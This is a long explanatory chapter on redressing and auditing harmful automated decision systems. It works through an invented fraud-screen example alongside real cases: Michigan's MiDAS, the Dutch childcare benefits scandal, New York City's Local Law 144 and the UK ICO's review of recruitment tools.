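Many appeals start with a form behind a login, which excludes anyone whose account the company has suspended. The form may also exclude people who have no internet connection, read its language poorly, or use a screen reader that doesn't work with it. Colorado requires notices to be reasonably accessible to people with disabilities and people with limited English, and the same standard makes sense for appeals.

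The company should accept appeals by phone, by letter and in person, and let a relative, adviser or union representative file one on someone's behalf. Staff who take a call should write down the appeal instead of sending the caller back to the website. Before launch, the company can ask 20 people, including some with disabilities and some who rarely use computers, to appeal a mock suspension with only the notice to guide them. If six of them give up, it should find out where they stopped and fix that step.

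Better access to appeals would expose more errors. If 30% of the honest customers in the invented example appealed and the same share won as before, the company would find 1,188 errors instead of 396. It would still miss 3,762, many of them affecting people who assumed that a company would not suspend an account without good reason.

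## Stopping a faulty system and repairing the harm

Each appeal corrects a single decision. If a fault in the invented fraud screen affects thousands of customers, the company has to stop the screen, find everyone it harmed and repair the harm without waiting for them to ask. The table shows one possible order for these steps, with invented deadlines.

| When | Step | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
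| First hour | Stop new suspensions, and anything that follows from old ones, such as account closures | Head of payments fraud, her deputy or the head of complaints |
| Same day | Start the replacement and copy the evidence | Fraud operations manager |
| Two days | Tell the supplier, and check which authorities to inform | Head of payments fraud |
| One week | List everyone affected, reopen accounts and write to customers | Head of complaints |
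| Four months | Check the old cases and pay compensation | Head of complaints |
| Before restart | Establish the causes and test the changes | Chief risk officer |
| Closure | Confirm on a random sample that people got their remedy | Chair of the risk committee |

Any of the three people in the first row can stop the screen on their own, either at the agreed trigger levels or earlier if something looks wrong. They don't need to be certain. Using the earlier invented costs (€400 for each honest customer suspended and €100 for each missed fraud), stopping the screen for a day lets through about 30 more frauds, at a cost of €3,000, while running it for a day suspends 165 honest customers, at a cost of €66,000.

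Technicians often want to fix a fault immediately, but doing so can destroy evidence of what happened. Before anyone changes anything, the company should copy the model version, prompts, threshold, inputs and logs, and switch off automatic deletion. It should ask the supplier in writing to do the same.

### What replaces the system

The company can stop the screen completely, suspend only accounts with very high scores, or have a person decide on every flag. The table uses the earlier test results and costs, and assumes that reviewers release 80% of honest customers and miss no fraudsters.

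| Response (invented, one month) | Honest customers suspended | Frauds missed | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | 4,950 | 100 | €1,990,000 |
| Full stop | 0 | 1,000 | €100,000 |
| Suspend only above 0.99 | 30 | 680 | €80,000 |
| A person decides on every flag | 990 | 100 | €406,000, plus 1,463 hours of work |

Raising the threshold does the least harm here, but only if high scores still indicate fraud. If a faulty data feed has pushed scores up, honest customers may now be the ones above 0.99. Nobody knows in the first hours whether this has happened, so the company should stop the system completely and raise the threshold only after testers have checked a sample of the highest scores.

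A full stop can last much longer than intended. The Dutch benefits office halted its intensive checks in 2020, after wrongly accusing thousands of parents of fraud, and began restarting them in phases only in 2025. The government can't say how much it lost to fraud and error, partly because of that halt, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). An agency that stops a system should therefore put a substitute in place, such as holding large payments, and set a date to review the stop.

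An office that returns to manual decisions needs trained staff the same day, and those staff may repeat the system's mistake if they work from the same data. The safest replacement for the system also depends on what happens to people while nobody is making decisions. If a faulty system approves benefit claims, switching it off could leave everyone unpaid, so the office should keep paying existing claimants while staff handle new claims.

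### Michigan's MiDAS

From 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud without human backup, according to GovTech. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the results and that it had automatically added large fines, Bridge Michigan reports. A lawyer for the state disclosed in court that MiDAS had also looked for fraud in claims from the previous six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*. The notices gave no reasons, and some people learned of the accusation only when the state took money from their wages or tax refunds, according to MLPP, a Michigan policy group.

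The best-known error rate, 93%, covers only the first cases the state re-examined. It reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of those it reviewed, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Staff may have prevented some errors, but they missed many. In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged quarterly wages, much as Robodebt averaged annual incomes, and someone who checks a claim against averaged wages sees the same false discrepancy as the computer.

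The final review covered 62,784 cases involving 49,910 people. Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017) gives a reversal rate of 85%, which would mean about 53,400 false accusations. MLPP gives a figure of more than 44,000, or about 70% of the cases. The 85% rate probably applies only to cases that the computer decided alone.

There were warnings while MiDAS was running. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, four months before the agency stopped the automatic decisions, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Judges upheld the fraud finding in only 8% of appeals (Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017)). But the backlog had begun to grow before MiDAS started, so officials could treat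 it as a staff shortage. According to a September 2014 consultant's report quoted by GovTech, a backlog of tasks from older cases made up 33% of the agency's workload. Poor notices also kept people from appealing in time, which hid part of the problem. It seems nobody was responsible for stopping the system when the agency kept losing appeals.

In 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that bound it not to make fraud findings by computer alone (the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017)). By August, it was refunding more than $20.8 million (the agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017)).

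A class action for damages, *Bauserman*, took much longer. People who had lost money filed it in 2015, and a state Supreme Court decision in 2019 reduced the number who could be paid, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). A judge approved a $20 million settlement on 29 January 2024. The class had about 3,000 members, who would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The judge called it "a 100 percent settlement or better" for those the lawyers could represent (MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024)). The class made up about 6% of the 49,910 people in the review.

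### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Parents in the Netherlands can claim an income-based childcare allowance. The tax administration used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications its staff should examine, and one input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Other parents came under suspicion without the model, because investigators targeted everyone who used a particular childcare agency.

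The model influenced who was investigated, but law and policy made the consequences ruinous. A parent who couldn't account for a small part of her costs might have to repay the whole year's allowance. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. Officials also refused payment plans to people they accused of intent or gross negligence. A fairer model would have spread the investigations more evenly, but the parents it selected would have faced the same demands.

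The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found indirect discrimination in 27 of the 31 individual complaints it ruled on and direct discrimination in one, according to *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). People chose to bring these complaints, so the figures don't show how common discrimination was.

Sandra Palmen, who later became the junior minister in charge of repairing the harm from the scandal, had warned about it as a lawyer at the benefits office. In March 2017, she wrote a memo saying that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and the National Ombudsman criticised the office later that year. Officials could point to court rulings in their favour, and the people who received the warnings had approved or defended the policy.

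By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for compensation and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims. Each victim receives at least €30,000, and the average so far is about €40,400. For material damage, the formula adds 25% of the amount the parent lost. It also adds €500 for every half-year the parent's problems lasted. Children of recognised victims can get up to €10,000, and the office had paid 115,368 of them by the same date.

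The work has been slow. By the end of 2023, three years after a parliamentary committee exposed the scandal, the office had fully assessed only about half of the applicants. It had finished almost all of these assessments by the end of 2025, but not the objections or the claims for further damage. Courts had set it 17,937 deadlines for decisions, and it had missed 14,083 of them, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

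In June 2026 the Council of State found that decisions on actual damage had stalled completely and that fines for lateness no longer helped. A district court kept imposing the fines because parents have no other way to enforce a ruling (Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie*).

The operation had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025. About €1.7 billion of that went to the main compensation payments to parents, and the rest covered costs such as children's payments, debts, support and administration. By October 2026 the budget was approaching €12 billion (NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*). The government wants to finish by the end of 2027, but the most popular route for extra damages handles about 300 claims a month and needs to handle at least 675 (Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel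 dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*).

### Finding everyone affected

A look-back is a search of past decisions for everyone affected by a discovered fault. If the company finds the invented screen's fault after one month, it has 4,950 wrongful flags to trace. After 12 months, it has 59,400. The log doesn't mark which flags were wrong, so the company has to search all of the year's 70,200 flags to find them.

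| Invented look-back | Fault found after 1 month | Fault found after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Flags to re-examine | 5,850 | 70,200 |
| Wrongful flags among them | 4,950 | 59,400 |
| Hours, at 15 minutes each | 1,463 | 17,550 |
| Time for 12 reviewers | About 1 month | About 1 year |

The screen may have flagged some customers more than once. In Michigan, the 62,784 cases involved 49,910 people, or about 1.26 cases each. At that ratio, 59,400 wrongful flags would affect about 47,200 customers.

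The search for affected cases should start from the last date on which a check showed the system working, since the fault may have begun before anyone noticed it. It should select cases by the date of the system's decision, because a search of Michigan's claims from 2013 to 2015 would have missed the people whom MiDAS accused over older claims. The company also has to trace every use of each wrong flag. If the lending department refused overdrafts because of it, or analysts used it to train the next model, the refusals and the training data need correcting too.

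The company must contact people who never complained, because they may still be innocent and may still have been harmed. If 40% of the honest customers complained, as in the earlier example, correcting only the cases that drew complaints would miss 35,640 of the 59,400 wrongful flags.

An application deadline leaves out some of the same people. The State of Michigan (2023) warned *Bauserman* claimants that it might refuse late claims. In the Netherlands, 286 parents applied for additional damages between April and June 2026, after the deadline had passed for many of them, according to Officiële bekendmakingen. For people wronged over other benefits, the Dutch office uses the better method of contacting them itself, since it already knows who they are. About 4,800 have received money without applying.

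### Reversing decisions and paying for the harm

About 85% of the 70,200 flags are wrong, so the company shouldn't keep customers waiting while it examines them all. It can reopen every account that scored 0.99 or below, with a temporary limit on large payments. That leaves 4,200 flags, which 12 reviewers can check in about three weeks.

Compensation should wait for a check, because paying €400 for each of the 10,800 correct flags would cost €4.3 million. The check would take 36 reviewers about four months (17,550 hours) and cost about €530,000 at €30 an hour. But the result of a quick check should not be final. The Dutch office initially failed to recognise 14,805 parents whom it accepted after a fuller assessment, about a third of all recognised victims.

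A reversal also has to reach everyone who acts on the old decision. After Michigan cleared a woman of fraud, the state still took nearly $300 from her benefits every two weeks for an alleged debt, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). The company should get written confirmation that debt collectors and credit bureaus have corrected their records, and check some of the records itself.

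Repayment doesn't undo the harm people suffer while they are without the money. According to a ruling by the District Court of The Hague on 25 November 2026, the Dutch benefits office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from one mother, though part of this was justified. It seized her wages from 2017 to 2022, at one point leaving her €1,359 a month out of gross pay of about €3,718. She said that she lost her home twice, which the State did not dispute, and that all €197,092 of her compensation went to debts.

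The court also held the State liable to her three children, because the State had taken too little account of their interests. The children had already received between €6,000 and €8,000 each. The court treated the family as exceptional, so the ruling doesn't automatically help other children, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. Eight days later, Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

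The company in the example should refund all fees with interest, pay a fixed sum without requiring proof, and offer an individual assessment to people who lost more, as the second Robodebt settlement does. If 5% of the 47,200 customers want an assessment and each takes three hours, the work will occupy five staff for about a year. Some people also need practical help. A customer with a damaged credit record may need a letter to her landlord, and a driver who lost his account needs it back with his old rating. A former employer can offer someone their job back but may have already filled it, and a family can't return to a home where somebody else now lives.

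### Looking past the last person involved

Root-cause analysis means tracing a failure back through the conditions that made it possible, until the organisation reaches causes it can change. Suppose a reviewer confirmed the suspension of an honest customer because the file showed a login from abroad. The location was wrong because the supplier had changed its data feed without notice, as the contract allowed. The software gave the reviewer no other evidence, and her manager had raised her daily caseload from 24 to 40. Disciplining her would be the quickest response, but it would leave these causes in place.

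One way to test whether the reviewer who confirmed a mistaken suspension was the cause is to give the same file to five of her colleagues under the same conditions. If four of them also confirm the suspension, replacing her won't help.

The company should also test the other suspected causes by rerunning the year's cases with each cause corrected. If repairing the feed removes only 6,000 of the 59,400 wrongful flags, most of the harm had another cause. In this example, it was the decision to suspend people based on a flag that is right only 15.4% of the time. The analysis therefore has to include whoever approved that decision, and someone outside the fraud department should lead it.

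People can also blame the technology for human decisions. Officials in Michigan chose to let MiDAS impose fines without a check, and Dutch officials chose to reclaim whole allowances over small gaps in the paperwork. Blaming only the algorithm would have left these policies in place.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, or breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights. The last category is the most relevant to decisions about people because it can include unlawful discrimination in hiring or credit.

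The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or reasonably likely did. The latest dates run from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident:

- 15 days in general;
- 10 days if someone has died; and
- two days for a widespread infringement, which harms people in several EU countries, or for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

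A provider can send an incomplete report first and add details later. It must investigate the incident, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later work on the causes. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, or report the incident itself if it can't reach the provider.

These duties begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, as do the Act's other high-risk duties. The invented screen probably falls outside them, but the company could still adopt the 15-day limit for reporting to its own board.

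### Restarting the system and closing the case

The chief risk officer should agree to a restart only if the company has corrected the main causes, the new version has passed the original tests and a fresh shadow run, and a reviewer will examine each account before it is suspended. If the screen can't pass, the company should retire it.

The case stays open after the system restarts, because customers may still be waiting for money or a corrected record. Before closing it, the risk committee can have staff contact 300 people chosen at random from those whose harm is recorded as repaired. If all 300 have their accounts, money and corrected records, the committee can use the rule of three to conclude, with about 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the people in that group are still missing any of these. People who don't answer should count as unresolved until staff have tried other ways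 to reach them.

Longer-term changes still need a deadline and someone responsible for them after everyone has moved on to other work. A Dutch minister promised parliament yearly reports on the recommendations of a later inquiry into fraud policy. According to a ministry note published by 1848.nl, parliament received no progress report, partly because the cabinet fell in June 2025. The company should assign each remaining change to a post, so that whoever holds that post next inherits the deadline.

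## Auditing the oversight itself

The department that enforces New York City's law on AI in hiring had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" to help staff decide whether an employer had broken the law. State auditors found that staff had not used it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). An audit that checked only whether the department had a written procedure would have missed this failure.

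Controls on automated decisions can fail in the same way. Suppose the company in the invented example has restarted its fraud screen, and a reviewer must now examine each of the 1,350 accounts a month that score above 0.97 before the company suspends it. The company has a written rule, three trained reviewers and 1,350 completed review forms. It would have all of these even if the reviewers clicked "confirm" without opening a file. To tell whether the reviewers are examining the accounts, an auditor has to find out what happened to particular customers.

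### Tracing decisions and testing the controls

The auditor should draw a random sample from the system's own log, because a list from the fraud team may leave out embarrassing cases. For each case she collects the input data, the score, the records the reviewer opened, the reason he gave, the notice to the customer and the result of any appeal. The log may be incomplete, so she also takes 30 customers who phoned about a blocked account and looks for them in it. If four are missing, some suspensions are bypassing the controls, and a sample from the log would not have shown them.

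Reinvestigating 100 of the suspensions would show whether review catches errors. In the invented figures, 600 of the 1,350 accounts are fraudulent. If reviewers release 80% of the 750 honest customers and no fraudsters, about 80 of the 100 suspensions will be right. If they release only 20% of the honest customers, about 50 will be right.

**Rerunning decisions.** The auditor repeats the company's monthly rerun of old records, but picks the records herself. This depends on what the company kept. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifiable records of what AI agents claim, points out that auditing an opaque hiring tool means reconstructing each candidate's score from logs.

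An auditor can also repeat the human review by giving closed files to another reviewer who doesn't know the original result. High agreement between the two reviewers may mean little. If each confirmed 90% of flags at random, they would still agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases, so an agreement rate of 85% would be barely better than chance.

Reviewers tend to work more carefully when an auditor is watching, so the auditor should compare the day she watched with the log for other days. If reviewers kept files open for 14 minutes while she was there but for three minutes the week before, the three-minute figure better reflects their ordinary work.

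The auditor should interview the people affected. The company's records can show that it sent a notice, but she has to ask customers whether they received and understood it. She should include honest customers who never appealed, because the appeals file doesn't show why they gave up.

**Testing the power to stop.** The auditor compares the dates when a figure passed its trigger level with the dates when somebody paused the screen. If the figures passed a trigger four times and nobody acted, the power to pause isn't working in practice. If no figure ever passed its trigger, she can hold a drill and ask the deputy to pause the screen at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. The screen catches about 20 frauds a day, worth €100 each, so an hour's pause costs the company about €80.

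### Who carries out the audit

An auditor needs access to see what went wrong, independence to report it, and some power to get it changed, but few auditors have all three.

| Who audits | Access | Independence | Power to compel change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Usually widest, including staff and live systems | Limited, because the company employs the auditors | Can report to the board but not overrule it |
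| Paid external auditor | Whatever the contract allows | A separate firm, but the client pays and often sets the scope | Can refuse to give a favourable opinion |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | Independent of the company | Orders and fines |
| Journalists and researchers | Public records, leaks, their own tests, and what the organisation shares | Usually greatest | None, apart from publicity |

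Lighthouse Reports had to rely on Amsterdam for its figures on the city's welfare model, and the Dutch data protection authority took six years after the drivers' complaint to fine Uber. Internal auditors could have examined either system within days if their superiors had wanted them to.

A company can make up for some of these weaknesses. Its risk committee, rather than the head of payments fraud, should hire the external auditor and let her choose the sample. It should also publish a summary of her report. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which examines a system at the education agency DUO, notes that auditors' reports often stay private, so other organisations can't learn from them.

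### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City has gone further than most places in making audits compulsory. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls its Local Law 144 one of the first laws in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems. Since 5 July 2023, employers who use an automated tool to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement in hiring or promotion have had to

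- commission an independent bias audit every year;
- post a summary of the results on a website; and
- tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance.

The penalty is up to $1,500 per violation per day. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, two of the three grounds on which Derek Mobley is suing Workday.

Under the rules reproduced in the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If the tool selects people, this is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule. If the tool only scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median (the middle score of all candidates).

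Comparing how many men and women score above the median can miss disparities in who gets interviewed. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men and 4 are women, then women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview. The posted audit would not show this difference.

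The audit also doesn't ask whether the tool picks suitable people. A tool that chose candidates by lottery would get excellent ratios.

### How few employers posted an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a separate count by Groves and colleagues, who found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

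The compliance rate can't be calculated from the 18 out of 391 employers (4.6%) that complied, because nobody knows how many of the 391 used a tool that the law covers. The rate would be 100% if 18 did, but 9% if 200 did. An outsider can't tell an employer that broke the law from one that had nothing to post.

Almost all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, since an employer with a bad result has a strong reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to it.

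### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The responsible department had checked 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems.

The department relied on complaints to find other violations. The comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services company, gives the count as nine of 12 calls. With so few calls, the true share could be anywhere from about 43% to 95%, but even 43% would make the hotline unreliable. The post also reports that the department received two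 complaints in two years. Rejected applicants seldom know that a tool scored them, so there would probably have been few complaints even if the hotline had worked.

The department agreed to carry out most of the comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train staff across its divisions, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt advise employers to expect stronger enforcement. The comptroller could check whether enforcement has improved by repeating the phone calls and reviewing a new batch of audits.

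New York City's law remains in place, and Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) still listed the city among the places with such protections on 20 November. In December 2025 the state's governor signed an amendment that expressly allows discrimination claims based on disparate impact. According to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*, city guidance doesn't require an employer to act on an audit's results, but an employer that posts a bad ratio and keeps using the tool now runs a clearer legal risk.

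### Whether design, definitions or enforcement failed

The comptroller criticizes the enforcement of Local Law 144, while *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* criticizes the law's definition of a covered tool because it gives employers "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at both the score and the CV can therefore conclude that the tool is exempt.

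Other critics think the audit is badly designed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave open how the auditor gets access to the system, what evidence she collects and how she interprets it, so two auditors could examine the same tool and publish different results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, raise problems with the data, the groups covered and the impact ratios. Their firm sells software for these audits, which gives them a commercial interest but also practical experience.

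The evidence about enforcement is the strongest, because the comptroller's staff repeated the department's work and got a different result. But stricter checks of posted audits would not have reached the 373 employers in the student investigation that had posted none. Each could have claimed that its tool was exempt, and the department could have disproved this only by inspecting how recruiters used the tool. The law's definition of a covered tool therefore probably explains more of the missing audits than lax enforcement does. Once an employer posts an audit, the audit's design matters, because even a flawless report gives little information about who gets an interview.

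The city could fix much of this by requiring every employer that uses a scoring tool to file a short declaration, giving its reasons if it claims an exemption. The department could then inspect a random sample of the exemptions. The department would still have to find employers that filed nothing, but suppliers' customer lists would help.

### The UK review of recruitment tools

Findings from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, support the criticism of New York's definition. For *Recruitment rewired*, the ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers from March 2025 to January 2026. It asked how they used automation and personal data in hiring, and reviewed their privacy notices and impact assessments. The employers volunteered, and the ICO stresses that this was "not an audit or investigation".

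The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers believed their tools only supported decisions, but the evidence indicated otherwise. Hiring managers could see every candidate's score and answers, but often didn't look at those of low scorers. In one case study, a tool marked candidates red, amber or green. The manager had been trained to review everyone, but he concentrated on the greens and only glanced at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts these rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button.

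The ICO also found an employer that didn't track how often a reviewer offered a job to someone with a red score. An auditor can count these cases in an afternoon. If 600 candidates got a red score and none advanced, the reviewers are probably adding nothing. To check, the auditor can place a few strong applications among the red-scored ones and see whether the reviewers notice.

The ICO's findings on bias are mixed. *Key findings* reports that many employers had not fully assessed whether their results were biased and that only a few reviewed them regularly. But *Fairness, bias and discrimination* credits many with good practice, such as asking developers about their tests or running trials. These findings can both be true if employers ask their suppliers about bias more often than they check their own results. Some employers had also not completed a data protection impact assessment before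 using the tools, and many of the assessments the ICO read did not meet the legal minimum.

The findings may be too favourable, because employers with something to hide were less likely to volunteer. The ICO also examined procedures rather than outcomes, so it can't say how many suitable people the tools rejected.

It now expects employers either to have a person meaningfully consider every candidate at each stage, including those with low scores, or to accept that the decisions are solely automated and provide the legal safeguards, such as human review on request. Either way, they should test regularly for bias, consider monthly reviews, and tell candidates how the automation works and how to challenge a result.

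The audit sample should include people rejected by simple yes-or-no filters, such as a question about the right to work in Britain. The ICO doesn't regard these filters as decisions, because they apply a fixed rule without evaluating the candidate, but they still reject applicants who misread the question.

The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably making automated decisions about job candidates, and all of them committed to act on its recommendations, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026). In 2024, it audited several providers of recruitment tools with their consent and made almost 300 recommendations, all of which the companies accepted at least in part (ICO, 2024). Accepting a recommendation is easy, though, and only a later inspection can show whether a company has carried it out.

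The regulator could compel more than this through its enforcement and audit powers, but whether it will use them is less certain. In June 2026 critics threatened it with legal action for allegedly ignoring thousands of complaints, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, and in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

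### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Suppliers sometimes offer a certificate as proof that their AI is well governed. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI. A certified organisation has shown an outside body that it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects problems.

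This is useful to know because a supplier without such routines is less likely to give notice of updates or find the cause of a fault. But the standard sets no maximum error rate, and the certifier doesn't investigate whether the customers a fraud screen suspended were honest. The invented company could in principle have obtained a certificate for its original screen if it had measured the 4,950 wrong suspensions a month, recorded them as a risk and accepted them under its own procedure.

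A buyer should also read the scope of the certificate, since it may cover one product or office and not the model on offer.

### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use, so that journalists, researchers and citizens know what to investigate. New York City publishes one every year under Local Law 35, and its technology office says the March 2026 edition documented a record number of tools. But the city relies on its agencies to report their own tools, so the list may be incomplete. A state audit identified this weakness this year, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). The record may mean that agencies use more tools, report more of them, or both. The comptroller had already found in 2023 that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State (2023).

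An auditor can estimate how many tools a register is missing by making a second list without consulting the register. Suppose a city's register contains 60 tools. The auditor searches invoices and the letters that agencies send to citizens, and finds 40 tools, of which 24 are in the register. Since the register has 24 / 40 = 60% of these, it probably has about 60% of all the city's tools, so the total is about 60 / 0.6 = 100.

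This assumes that a tool's chance of appearing in one list doesn't depend on whether it is in the other. In practice, agencies are more likely to report a large purchased system, which also leaves more invoices. The true total is then above 100, and the register is less complete than it seems. Small tools made by an agency's own staff and simple calculations like Robodebt's are the most likely to be missing from both lists.

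The entries also need checking because they can go out of date, as Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check did. For a sample of entries, the auditor should compare the description with the latest test results and ask the staff who use the system whether the description matches what they see.

### A one-page audit of the fraud screen

The invented company's risk committee could commission the following audit once a year from someone outside the fraud department. The limits would have to suit the company's own figures. For example, if reviewers release 80% of honest customers and no fraudsters, a random sample of 100 suspensions has less than a 1% chance of including fewer than 70 frauds, so finding fewer than 70 is a strong sign that review isn't working.

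| Question | Evidence wanted | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does the log contain every suspension? | 30 customers who phoned about a blocked account, traced back to the log | Any customer missing |
| Are the suspensions right? | 100 random suspensions, investigated again | Fewer than 70 frauds |
| Can the company reproduce its decisions? | 50 cases that the auditor reruns herself | Any score that differs without an explanation |
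| Do reviewers examine the evidence? | Records they opened, time per file, and a day of observation | Files open less than half as long on ordinary days as on the observed day |
| Do reviewers recognise honest customers? | Six months of seeded cases | Fewer than 70% recognised |
| Do customers know what happened and how to appeal? | Interviews with the honest customers found among the 100 suspensions | More than a quarter did not know they could appeal |
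| Do successful appeals restore the account? | 30 successful appeals, followed to the customer's account and credit record | Anyone still locked out or wrongly listed as a fraudster |
| Can somebody stop the screen? | Trigger dates compared with pauses, and an unannounced night drill | A trigger that nobody acted on, or suspensions continuing an hour after the order |
| Does the board see the errors? | The last three board reports, compared with the auditor's figures | Reports that count reviews but give no error rate |
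| Did the company correct earlier faults? | Last year's findings, each tested again | The same fault two years running |
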